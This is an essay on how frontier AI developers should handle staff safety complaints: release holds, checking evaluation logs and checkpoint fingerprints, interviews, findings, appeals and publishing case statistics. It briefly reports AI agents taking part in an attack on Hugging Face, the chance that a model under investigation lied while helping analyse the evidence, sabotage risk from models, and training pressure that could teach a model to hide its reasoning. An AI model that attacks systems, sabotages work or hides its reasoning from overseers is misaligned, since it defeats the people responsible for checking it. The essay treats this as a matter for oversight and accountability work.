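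The hold in the timetable lasts longer than five working days, so the chair would have to extend it no later than Tuesday 16 March. The test result should be available by then.

Companies can reasonably object to holding a release. Launch dates are tied to contracts and events, a rival may release its model first, and an employee who disliked a product could file a complaint the day before every launch. Requiring factual grounds for a hold would limit this abuse. The head of compliance could order one only if the report alleges that a specific test or safeguard is missing, a search of the records finds no evidence of it, and the release would come before the investigation could finish. A general worry would not meet those conditions. The chair could still order a hold in a risk-judgement case, but would have to give reasons.

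The costs are easier to compare with a little arithmetic. A hold is worth ordering if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the hold prevents serious harm, H is the size of that harm and C is the cost of the delay. Suppose a week's delay costs $10 million, and the harm in question is $1 billion in damage, which is SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. The hold is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the damage. Nobody can estimate p that precisely before the test, which is another reason to rely on a factual trigger instead of asking a busy executive to guess.

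A hold can also expose the person who complained, because if a launch suddenly stops, the whole team will know that somebody complained. A conditional hold is less conspicuous. In the example, the release software could list the biology test as outstanding, as it might for any late test.

The order should state what it covers, because the company may already be using the model internally when the report is made, and stopping the public release would not stop that use. If the missing test concerns theft of the weights or loss of control, internal use may be more dangerous than public release.

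### Reading the logs

Most of the evidence in a framework case comes from four kinds of record, and each can mislead.

Evaluation logs contain the questions a model received, its answers and the test settings. The investigator has to check that the test finished, since a crashed run may leave a plausible-looking score for just the first hundred questions. A low score may also reflect the settings rather than a lack of ability, since a model may do much worse on a hard task if it has no software tools or only one attempt.

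Checkpoints show which model the team tested. Software can compute a fingerprint from a checkpoint file, and the fingerprint changes if the file does. If the fingerprint in the test log doesn't match the one in the deployment record, the team tested a different model from the one it released. Deployment records also show when each version went into use, who could use it, and which safeguards were on.

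Decision memos help show what the people who approved the release knew. Suppose a memo lists biology testing as complete, but the log shows that the team tested only an earlier version. The approvers may have been misled, or they may have known and considered that testing good enough, so the investigator has to ask them.

Few people can read these records well, and at a single company most of them may have worked on the model. Dividing the task helps. Any competent engineer from another team can compare two fingerprints, so a specialist is needed only to judge whether further training could have changed the result. If every specialist was involved in the release, one of them can explain the records as a witness while someone else asks the questions and writes the finding.

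Rerunning the test is often better than arguing about it, because a fresh result doesn't depend on anyone's memory or good faith. But the result only shows whether the model passes now, so the investigator still has to establish whether the company broke its framework.

### The access METR had at OpenAI

The investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face is the best public example of outsiders trying to establish facts inside a frontier developer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the terms in unusual detail. METR and OpenAI agreed on 29 July that three researchers would answer seven questions about what the models did and why, including one that OpenAI had asked for.

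The researchers first planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, on 5–6 and 15–16 August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it gave the team about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already described the access it thought such investigations needed. The August terms covered only part of that access.

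| What METR had called for | What it received |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | It could run one of the two, but not the main one, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either |
| Complete records of the models' actions | About 1,300 transcripts, which METR believed covered the vast majority of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
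| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training |
| An assessment of the developer's planned fixes | Outside the agreed questions |

OpenAI's own investigation, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and events after 13 July were also out of scope. METR could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure.

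An investigator who receives logs from the team under investigation should ask how the team chose them, and then test whether anything is missing. For METR's first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted in its draft report that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. To check the larger set, METR tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their transcripts. It substantially revised its report after each return visit.

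The AI agents that METR used for much of the analysis made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR found no sign that the model had lied in the analysis but could not rule this out. A company that uses a model to sort the evidence in a complaint about that model has the same problem and should at least have a person check a random sample of the files the model set aside.

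OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general terms of the work. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admitted that it worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. Employees may reasonably wonder whether an investigator who hopes to be invited back is fully independent.

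Longer access doesn't guarantee a report that others can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

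The embedded METR team that Anthropic announced in October has better terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic may redact only certain categories of information, such as customer data, privileged material and some details of model architecture. A company that hires an outside investigator for a complaint could use a similar list. The two should agree on it before the work begins, because by the end both will know which facts are embarrassing.

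### Interviews

The important records should be safe before the investigator interviews anyone. It usually makes sense to interview people who run the testing systems and have no stake in the release first, then the testers, and the accused person last. The investigator can then show him the records and ask him to explain them.

Open questions work better than accusations. Asking "Which version did you test?" lets the team lead describe a mix-up that the investigator hadn't considered, while asking "Why did you skip the test?" assumes that he skipped it. The investigator should record what the team lead said and was shown, and let him correct the notes.

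The investigator must also avoid exposing the engineer. If he interviews only the two people who could have seen the missing log, each will know who complained. He should interview several others as well and ask everyone the same opening questions about how the release went. OpenAI may use its Integrity Line to invite an anonymous employee to a meeting, but the employee decides whether to accept.

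Witnesses need protection as well. OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who takes part in an investigation or helps someone else raise a concern. A junior tester may not know this, so the investigator should tell him before questioning him.

ISO/TS 37008 also provides for written and verbal cautions to deter people from disclosing information about the case. These can protect the employee's identity and stop witnesses from coordinating their stories. In California, a caution must still leave staff free to make legally protected disclosures, such as a report to the Attorney General. A lawyer should add that exception to the standard form.

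### How sure the investigator has to be

A standard of proof is the degree of confidence an investigator needs before making a finding. OpenAI's policy doesn't set one, and ISO/TS 37008 calls only for investigators to work objectively from factual evidence. SB 53's standards of proof apply to retaliation lawsuits and don't bind an internal investigator.

Many workplace investigations use the balance of probabilities, which means the investigator upholds an allegation if it is more likely true than false. This is a sensible default for framework breaches. A higher standard, such as clear and convincing evidence, would make it harder to punish an innocent person, but it would also let a company reject an allegation that was probably true. A company that wants stronger evidence before dismissing an employee can apply the higher standard to that decision alone.

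Taking precautions should require less evidence than upholding an allegation. If the investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that the team skipped the test, she cannot uphold the allegation, but the company should delay the model's release until it finds out.

If the testers remember running the test but nobody can find a log, the investigator may be unable to decide who is right. A framework requires tests so that the company has evidence that the model passed before it goes ahead, so a result that nobody can produce should count as no result. The company should run the test again even if it can't establish whether anyone skipped it.

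### Four possible outcomes

The introduction to ISO/TS 37008 mentions only two outcomes, substantiated and unsubstantiated. Two more are useful:

- Substantiated: the evidence supports the allegation. For example, the logs contain no test of the final version, and the testers confirm that they didn't run one.
- Partly substantiated: the evidence supports some of the allegations. The team skipped the test, but it did so because of a scheduling error and not to save the launch date.
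- Unsubstantiated: the investigator had enough evidence to decide and it does not support the allegation. A log turns up in another folder, with a fingerprint that matches the final version.
- Undetermined: the evidence is too weak to decide either way. The logging system has erased the relevant week, and the testers disagree about what happened.

Many organisations would file that last case as unsubstantiated. That treats a report nobody could check like one that turned out to be wrong, and it rewards a team for losing its records. But investigators can also use "undetermined" to avoid an awkward decision, so anyone who chooses it should state what evidence is missing, why it is missing, and what would settle the question.

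Each allegation in a complaint should have its own outcome, because a single verdict could hide an allegation that needs more work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. If an employee had complained that the models were past the threshold and also dangerously risky, then on METR's view the allegation about danger would be unsubstantiated and the one about the threshold would be undetermined.

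KSL also reports METR's view that Anthropic's public Risk Report understated how much the company's AI development was accelerating. An understatement may come from an honest misjudgement, a redaction or a wish to reassure readers. An investigator would have to find out which before deciding whether it breached the RSP's promise of candid reports.

### Who signs and what the employee hears

The investigator should sign the findings of fact, and the second technical reader should sign to confirm that the findings follow from the evidence. Someone with authority over the release then signs the remedy. The head of compliance closes the case after checking that every step is complete. Nobody whose decision is in question should sign any of these.

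OpenAI's investigators take their findings to a manager before closing a case, which is normal when someone may be disciplined. But the investigator should finalize the findings of fact before that meeting, so that the manager can't negotiate them. A manager who disagrees can add a signed note to the file.

OpenAI promises to follow up about the outcome as transparently as it can while protecting privacy and meeting its legal obligations. For anonymous safety concerns, it promises only notice that the review is over, which need not include what the reviewers decided. A useful closing letter to the engineer might read:

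> The team had not run the required biology test on the version we planned to release. A second team has now run it, and the model scored below the threshold. We did not find that anyone skipped the test to save time. From 30 April, our release software will block any model without a matching test record. If you think we have missed something, you can appeal by 2 April.

This tells her the question, the finding, the remedy and her next option, but not whether the company disciplined anyone. If the investigator left out one of her allegations, the letter should say so and explain why.

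The person who reported the problem should see the draft findings, or a summary with sensitive details removed, before the case closes. She often knows exactly where to look, and might notice, for example, that the investigator had found a log for a different biology test with a similar name.

### Appeals

OpenAI's policy has no appeal procedure, as AIWI noted. OpenAI warns staff that it may not resolve every safety concern to the employee's "complete satisfaction". This warning is fair when the dispute is over a judgement, but it is a poor reason to refuse an appeal when the investigator has overlooked a log.

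An appeal can be short. The engineer might have ten working days to ask someone uninvolved in the case, such as a member of the board's safety committee, for a review. The appeal would need to argue that the investigator missed important evidence, had a conflict of interest, or answered the wrong question. The person accused should have the same right. If a release is close, the reviewer should decide within two or three days, and any hold on the release should stay in place until then.

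Allowing only one appeal per case, on limited grounds, should prevent the endless appeals that companies may fear. An appeal also gives the company a chance to correct a mistake before the employee goes to the Attorney General, which she remains free to do at any stage.

### Tracking the remedy

Running the missed test fixes only one release. ISO 37002 defines corrective action as eliminating the cause of a failure to meet a requirement and preventing it from happening again. In the engineer's case, the cause might be that the release checklist has a box for the biology test but no field for the version tested. If so, somebody would eventually tick the box wrongly again unless the checklist changed.

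A better remedy is the one in the letter, where the release software compares fingerprints and blocks any model whose fingerprint doesn't match. The file should name the person responsible for building this check, the deadline and the evidence that will show it works. Someone outside the team could test it by submitting a harmless model with the wrong fingerprint. Until the software blocks that model, the case manager should list the case as "findings closed, remedy open".

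ISO/TS 37008 covers monitoring and enforcement of remedies. OpenAI's policy says the company considers improvements to its policies and processes after an investigation, but doesn't say who makes sure they happen. This gap is easy to overlook because by the time the investigation ends, the release is over, the employee has her answer, and the staff who should build the new check have moved on to the next model.

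### Checking on the employee

OpenAI may contact an employee 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes to ask whether she needs support or has faced retaliation. Its policy offers this for certain kinds of concern, such as retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace. It neither includes nor rules out a report of a skipped safety test, though colleagues might resent the engineer who made one at least as much as someone who raised one of the listed concerns.

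The check should cover everyone who reports a concern and any witnesses. One conversation is not enough, because some retaliation takes longer than 45 days to appear. ISO 37002 lists poor performance ratings, changes of duties and isolation among its examples of harmful conduct, and at many companies the first performance rating after a complaint may be six months away. The case manager could schedule a second check for just after the next review and compare the engineer's rating and bonus with her earlier ones. If she stayed anonymous, the company can only ask her through the reporting tool.

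ISO 37002 also counts failing to take reasonable care to prevent harm to the employee as harmful conduct in itself, so a company that follows the standard can't simply wait for her to complain again.

### Signs of a bad closure

According to the hotline provider Safecall's summary, *ISO 37002 Whistleblowing Standards*, a proper ending includes feedback to the employee, a record of the outcome and lessons for the system. A file can contain all three and still have ended badly. Someone who reviews closed cases should look for these signs:

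- Someone relabelled the case. It began as an alleged breach and ended as a difference of opinion, with no new evidence in between.
- The question became narrower. The engineer asked whether the team had tested the final version, and the finding is that the right people approved the release.
- The company closed the case because the model had already shipped. The breach still happened, people are using the model, and the company can still test it, restrict it or withdraw it.
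- The company closed the case because the model later passed. A good result is reassuring about the model but doesn't explain why the test was missing.
- Nobody opened the logs. The finding rests on assurances from the team whose work was in question.
- The findings changed after a meeting with a manager, and the file contains no new evidence to explain the change.
- The outcome is "unsubstantiated" although the records that could have settled it were missing.
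- The investigator called the report too vague but never asked the employee a question.
- The employee left the company and the case ended with her departure.
- The only remedy is a reminder to staff, with no owner, no deadline and no way to tell whether it worked.

A single sign may have an innocent explanation. New evidence can justify reclassifying an alleged breach as a disagreement, and sometimes an investigator can answer only a narrower question before a release. The file should record that explanation in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the case to follow.

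The company should reopen a case when the explanation is missing or new evidence appears. For example, if an old checkpoint turns up in May and its fingerprint shows that the team tested the wrong model, the investigator should correct the finding even though the release was in March. A new letter should then go to the engineer and to anyone who relied on the old finding to approve another model.

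## Reporting case statistics to the board and the public

When a case closes, the engineer who complained gets a letter, but the directors and her colleagues learn nothing unless the company reports more widely. It can report a serious case as soon as it learns of it, regularly summarize every case in a few lines, or produce aggregate statistics, such as the number of complaints, their outcomes and handling times, without describing any single case. A company that promises "quarterly updates" should specify which kind of report it means, because the phrase could cover anything from a page on each case to a single number.

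### Who needs to know what

| | Board's safety committee | Staff | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a serious case | At once, while there is still a decision to make | When their own work relies on the finding | When it affects people outside, or contradicts something the company has published |
| Case summaries | Every quarter | No | No |
| Aggregate statistics | Every quarter | Every year | Every year |

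Directors need notices about individual cases because they can delay a release or pay for a second investigation. Statistics don't include the details they need to make those decisions. For example, a count of one open noncompliance report doesn't show that the model involved is due for release on Tuesday.

They need summaries to judge how well the staff below them handle complaints. The entry for the engineer's case might read:

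> A complaint received on 4 March alleged that the team had not run the required biology test on the final version of a model, and that the team lead had dropped the test to keep the launch date. A tester from another team investigated and found the first allegation substantiated and the second unsubstantiated. A second team ran the test before release, and the model passed. The remedy is software that blocks untested versions, due 30 April and not yet complete.

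A director can read this quarterly report in half a minute and ask who will check the new software. After a few quarters, she might also notice that the same manager keeps appearing in the reports.

Outsiders have good reason to ask whether the complaint channel works, and annual statistics are enough for them to judge. They can rarely do anything about a single case, and its details might expose the employee or the company's secrets. But a single case calls for public notice if, for example, the company announced that a model had passed a test and an investigator finds that nobody ran the test.

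### What Anthropic promises its board

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic gives its board quarterly updates and prompt notices. The policy allows Anthropic to tell the public about a serious substantiated report but doesn't require it. Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised more public disclosure than it does now, but less reporting to the board.

| | RSP 2.2 | RSP 3.4 | SB 53's rules on internal reports |
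|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reporting | The RSO "regularly" updates the board on substantial cases and overall trends | The board gets quarterly updates on all reports | Officers and directors get the disclosures and responses at least quarterly |
| Urgent reporting to the board | Any noncompliance that poses a material risk | Substantiated reports that involve a material safety risk | None |
| Reporting to the public | Periodic information on internal reports of noncompliance | Optional notice of the serious cases | None |

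Regular reporting is an improvement on the old wording, which covered only substantial cases. A Responsible Scaling Officer who wrongly dismissed a report would not have considered it substantial, so the directors might never have heard of it. But Anthropic doesn't define what an update must contain, and "three reports, none substantiated" would arguably be enough.

The rule on urgent cases has become narrower. Version 2.2 covered any noncompliance that posed a material risk, however the company found out about it. As worded, version 3.4 covers only breaches that someone reported, and only once the company has substantiated the report. It leaves out breaches found in routine internal reviews and grave allegations still under investigation, even though the investigation period may be the board's last chance to delay a release. The board should hear of any credible allegation that serious within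 a day or two, with a clear warning that nobody has yet established the facts.

In version 2.2 Anthropic also promised to "periodically release information on internal reports of potential instances of non-compliance". The governance commitments in version 3.4 no longer include this promise.

SB 53 and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) cover overlapping but different sets of complaints. SB 53, as published at Counsel Stack, requires a large developer to share "the disclosures and responses" themselves with its officers and directors, except those accused, so a count alone probably wouldn't comply. This duty applies to what covered employees submit through the anonymous process, including warnings of catastrophic danger that allege no breach. Anthropic's quarterly updates include named and anonymous reports from any member of staff, but only about breaches of the RSP. A board that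 relied on either source alone would miss some complaints, so it should ask for one list that combines them.

SB 53 requires the Attorney General to produce an annual report, starting in 2027, with anonymised, aggregated information about the employee reports the office has reviewed, so it won't cover complaints that stay inside a company.

### What the other developers publish

OpenAI's policy doesn't commit the company to giving the Audit Committee or the SSC a regular summary, or to publishing any figures. Employees have no public way to find out how many colleagues have used the Integrity Line or what resulted from their reports.

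No frontier developer seems to publish case statistics. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the page for its campaign on whistleblowing policies, grades companies on three levels of openness. A company at Level 0 has disclosed little more than that it has a policy. At Level 1 it has published the policy, and at Level 2 it also publishes evidence of how well the system works. AIWI graded OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, and none had reached Level 2. In December 2025 AIWI noted that Anthropic would be the first if it published reports on usage and outcomes.

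The Future of Life Institute described what eight developers had disclosed about whistleblowing by late 2025. The descriptions cover policies and channels but include no case numbers. The institute found no public policy for three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) has 16 questions on whistleblowing, on matters such as who oversees the system and how quickly it must respond, but none on how many reports a company received. The institute could get some numbers by adding that question. It keeps the same questions each time so that it can compare answers over the years, but adding one at the end wouldn't prevent that.

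The nearest thing to a published count is a sentence in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The report under review covered the risk that Anthropic's models might secretly sabotage the company's work or other people's. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about that report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of Responsible Scaling Policy noncompliance related to sabotage risks or the measures against them.

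The only known figure is zero, for one subject, up to October 2025. It might mean that Anthropic followed its rules on sabotage, that staff raised problems informally, or that they didn't trust the channel. METR published the figure but doesn't say that it checked it against case files.

### Public notice of single cases

Anthropic has been more open about individual failures than about complaints. In October 2024 it published a list of four ways it had fallen short of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had run some tests late, left basic techniques out of some tests, replaced some placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, and used a set of tests that was not designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. For each, it described the shortfall and what it had done or changed in response.

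A good public notice describes the remedy as well as the failure, so that readers can judge both. For example, readers can see that Anthropic responded to late tests partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that this would avoid rushed work. They may or may not agree, but they could not have judged that change from a count of "one breach, remedy completed".

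Anthropic disclosed a more serious lapse in its August 2026 Risk Report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. A software setting meant for internal use had switched off the bioweapon filters and the logging on contractors' conversations with its models. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

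The RSP requires each Risk Report to cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. This makes public notice of a serious breach less optional than the rule on complaints suggests, although the public may have to wait months for the next report. No similar rule requires the company to publish how many staff complained or how it treated them.

Anthropic also publishes statistics on appeals from users whose accounts it has banned. In the first half of 2026, it received about 398,000 appeals and overturned about 42,000 bans. It is therefore willing to publish how often its own decisions turn out to be wrong. These totals are too large to identify any user, but staff complaints probably number in the dozens at most, so statistics on them could reveal who complained.

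### A useful set of figures

Six figures would give directors a reasonable picture of the channel. Each needs a definition that doesn't change from year to year.

- Reports by kind. Count every report received in the period as noncompliance, misconduct, risk judgement or retaliation. Record both the first label and the final one, so that a reader can see how many alleged breaches became differences of opinion.
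- Share substantiated. Divide the cases substantiated in whole or in part by all the cases closed. Report undetermined cases separately.
- Median days to close, from the day the report arrived to the day the employee got the closing letter.
- Cases open beyond a limit, such as 90 days, including any that are still open.
- Cases that named a recipient, meaning complaints that accused someone who receives or investigates complaints.
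- Remedies completed, out of all those due by the end of the period.

The median is easy to misread without the fourth figure. If a company closes 20 easy cases in ten days each and leaves ten hard ones open for most of a year, its median time to close is still ten days.

AIWI suggests other statistics, including appeal rates, the share of reports that are anonymous, satisfaction among employees who filed reports, and the percentage of those employees who have since left the company. The departure rate could be very revealing at a large company. At a frontier developer, it would often be based on three or four people, and the company cannot track anyone who stayed anonymous, so it is better suited to a confidential board paper than to a public report.

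AIWI also recommends surveying staff anonymously on whether they know about the system and trust it. This may be its best suggestion, because a survey includes people who had a concern and decided not to report it.

### Thirty reports in a year

For example, a developer with 4,000 staff might receive 30 reports in a year, close all of them, and substantiate six. It would have 0.75 reports per 100 staff (30 ÷ 4,000 × 100) and a substantiation rate of 20% (6 ÷ 30).

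The 20% is exact as a description of that year. It is a much rougher guide to how often complaints at this company turn out to be right, because with so few cases one or two either way make a large difference. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. For small samples, statisticians often use Wilson's formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

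Here p is the observed rate of 0.2, n is 30, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.234 ± 0.139, or roughly 10% to 37%.

The next year the company again receives 30 reports and substantiates nine, a rate of 30%. The interval is about 17% to 48%, which overlaps heavily with the first year's. If nothing had changed, a gap of three or more cases between the two years would still appear about half the time. A headline saying that substantiated safety complaints rose 50% would be correct but almost meaningless. With ten times as many reports, 60 of 300 followed by 90 of 300, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, and the directors should want an explanation.

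Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but if eight testers report the same missing test, all eight reports will be right or wrong together. A company should therefore count distinct matters as well as reports.

Directors need not wait for a statistically significant result before acting, because even one substantiated report of a skipped bioweapons test is serious, whatever the rate. Statistics at this scale can show that the channel is in use and that cases don't stall, but they are poor evidence of a trend.

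### How a table can expose someone

The same 30 reports look harmless as a total. Here they are by kind and quarter:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncompliance | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Risk judgement | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Misconduct | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Retaliation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 30 |

Five of the 16 inner cells already contain only one report each. If only one employee fell out publicly with her manager in the spring, her colleagues can guess that she made the second quarter's retaliation complaint.

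Splitting the reports among five teams as well creates 80 cells. If the reports fell at random, about 55 cells would be empty and about 21 would contain one report each. One of those might read "biology testing, first quarter, noncompliance: 1". The engineer's team lead knows from his interview in March that somebody complained. If the table sorts reports by the complainant's team, he can use that cell to confirm that the complainant is one of the handful of people who work for him. A column for outcomes would also show him whether the investigator believed her.

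The usual protection is a minimum cell size. For example, the company publishes no number below five and writes "fewer than 5" instead, even when the true figure is zero. If the annual column leaves the retaliation cell blank but still lists 12, 11, 5 and a total of 30, anyone can subtract to find the two missing cases. The company has to merge two rows to prevent this, which here gives seven cases of misconduct or retaliation. Frequent updates cause a similar problem, because a running total that goes from seven to eight between April and May reveals that one report was made in that period.

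A public version for this company might contain only the following (the last four values are invented):

| Figure for the year | Published value |
|---|---|
| Reports | 30 (0.75 per 100 staff) |
| Noncompliance | 12 |
| Risk judgement | 11 |
| Misconduct or retaliation | 7 |
| Substantiated in whole or part | 6 of 30 |
| Median time to close | 24 days |
| Open for more than 90 days | Fewer than 5 |
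| Named a recipient | Fewer than 5 |
| Remedies completed | 7 of 9 |

Merging the rows hides the number of retaliation complaints, which many readers will want more than any other figure. The company could publish a total for these complaints every three years, when it may be large enough to keep the people involved from being identified. A much smaller developer might have to report all its figures this way.

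The board's safety committee can have the full table in confidence, but it rarely needs the breakdown by team because the case summaries already include any relevant details about where a problem arose.

### Why publish anything?

Statistics would let outsiders see whether anyone uses the channel. A company can publish an excellent policy that its staff ignore, and AIWI has some evidence that this happens. It interviewed current and former insiders at frontier developers and found that many didn't know about or understand their company's system. Some suspected that reporting would achieve nothing, or that the system was a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation".

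Published figures could ease employees' suspicion that reporting a concern changes nothing. An engineer who reads that colleagues made 30 reports last year, and that the company completed seven of nine remedies, has a reason to think that her own report might matter. The figures would do less to ease the suspicion that reporting leads to retaliation, because subtle consequences don't show up in a count of retaliation complaints.

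AIWI also cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. This is a good reason not to treat a high count as a sign of a bad company, though it doesn't prove that reports prevent trouble, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules.

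Publishing case statistics would not be unusual either. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies that AIWI quotes, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, most of them in the annual report. AIWI reasonably points out that companies that take their whistleblowing systems seriously should already have most of these numbers. Its suggestion that companies that don't measure such things probably don't care about their systems goes too far, because a company that receives four reports a year has little to measure.

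The best-known public precedent is the SEC's annual report to Congress on its whistleblower programme, which pays people whose information leads to a successful case. AIWI uses the 2021 report to show that three-quarters of award recipients had first raised the problem inside their company. Nobody outside the SEC could make that argument if it didn't publish these figures regularly. But the figure covers only people whose cases succeeded, and it leaves out those who had no need to go to the SEC because their employer fixed the problem.

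Raw counts can mislead. In the 2024 edition, the SEC reported a record 24,980 tips for the year but disclosed that two people had sent more than 14,000 of them, so readers could adjust the count. A developer should likewise disclose it if one employee files half of its reports.

### Misread numbers

The first company to publish its case statistics risks looking less safe than its rivals. If it announces 30 reports and they announce nothing, some journalists will write that it has 30 safety problems. A low figure can also make a company look safer than it is, and AIWI warns that few reports are "not necessarily" good.

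The company should publish several years of case statistics together, with the number of staff, the confidence interval and the results of the staff survey. Four reports are reassuring if 90% of staff know the channel and would use it, but not if only 30% would use it. It would help even more if several developers published on the same date with the same definitions. Developers have coordinated on harder things, and the Future of Life Institute's survey would be a convenient place to publish the figures.

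Case statistics will be difficult to compare across companies. A developer that logs every informal question as a report will have a higher count and a lower substantiation rate than one that logs only formal allegations, even if their staff have the same concerns.

### Pressure on the labels

People responsible for a public statistic will want it to look good. A head of compliance who must publish the share of noncompliance cases that were substantiated has a new reason to classify a breach as a disagreement, or a report as merely an inquiry. The pressure is greater under SB 53, because a substantiated breach of the company's safety framework may also violate state law. Company lawyers will reasonably ask why the company should publish figures that could be read as admissions.

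A company can publish the number of substantiated complaints without describing the breaches. A figure such as "6 of 30 substantiated" covers all four kinds of complaint, so it doesn't show how many were violations of law. The Attorney General could still ask, but could do so even if the figure weren't published. A company that dishonestly lowers the figure also takes a legal risk, since SB 53 forbids materially false statements about compliance with the framework.

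The board can remove some of the temptation to manipulate the statistics by not tying anyone's bonus to the number of reports or the share substantiated. It can reward prompt handling and completed remedies instead, though those need checking too.

An outside auditor is the best protection against favourable labels. With 30 cases, the auditor can read every file instead of a sample, and the published statement can be short:

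> We read all 30 case files and the log of informal inquiries. In three cases we disagreed with the company's label or outcome, and the company changed two of them. We found one inquiry that the company should have treated as a report. The published figures include these changes.

The auditor has to see the log of inquiries, because the files won't include cases that never became reports. The published statement should also include any unresolved disagreements.

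METR's work on the sabotage report shows why a company's own answers need this kind of check even when nobody is dishonest. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about its model. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure might teach a model to hide its thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also wanted to compare the company's answers with what employees believed, but at the time of writing it had managed to interview only one.

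Under the RSP, Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, and it could add such an audit to that review. Handling noncompliance reports is one of those procedures, so the reviewer could read the case files and certify the annual figures. Developers covered by the Illinois law will need an outside auditor from 2028 and could give that auditor the same task. They would have to ask for it explicitly, because neither SB 53 nor the Illinois audit requires anyone to verify the number of complaints.
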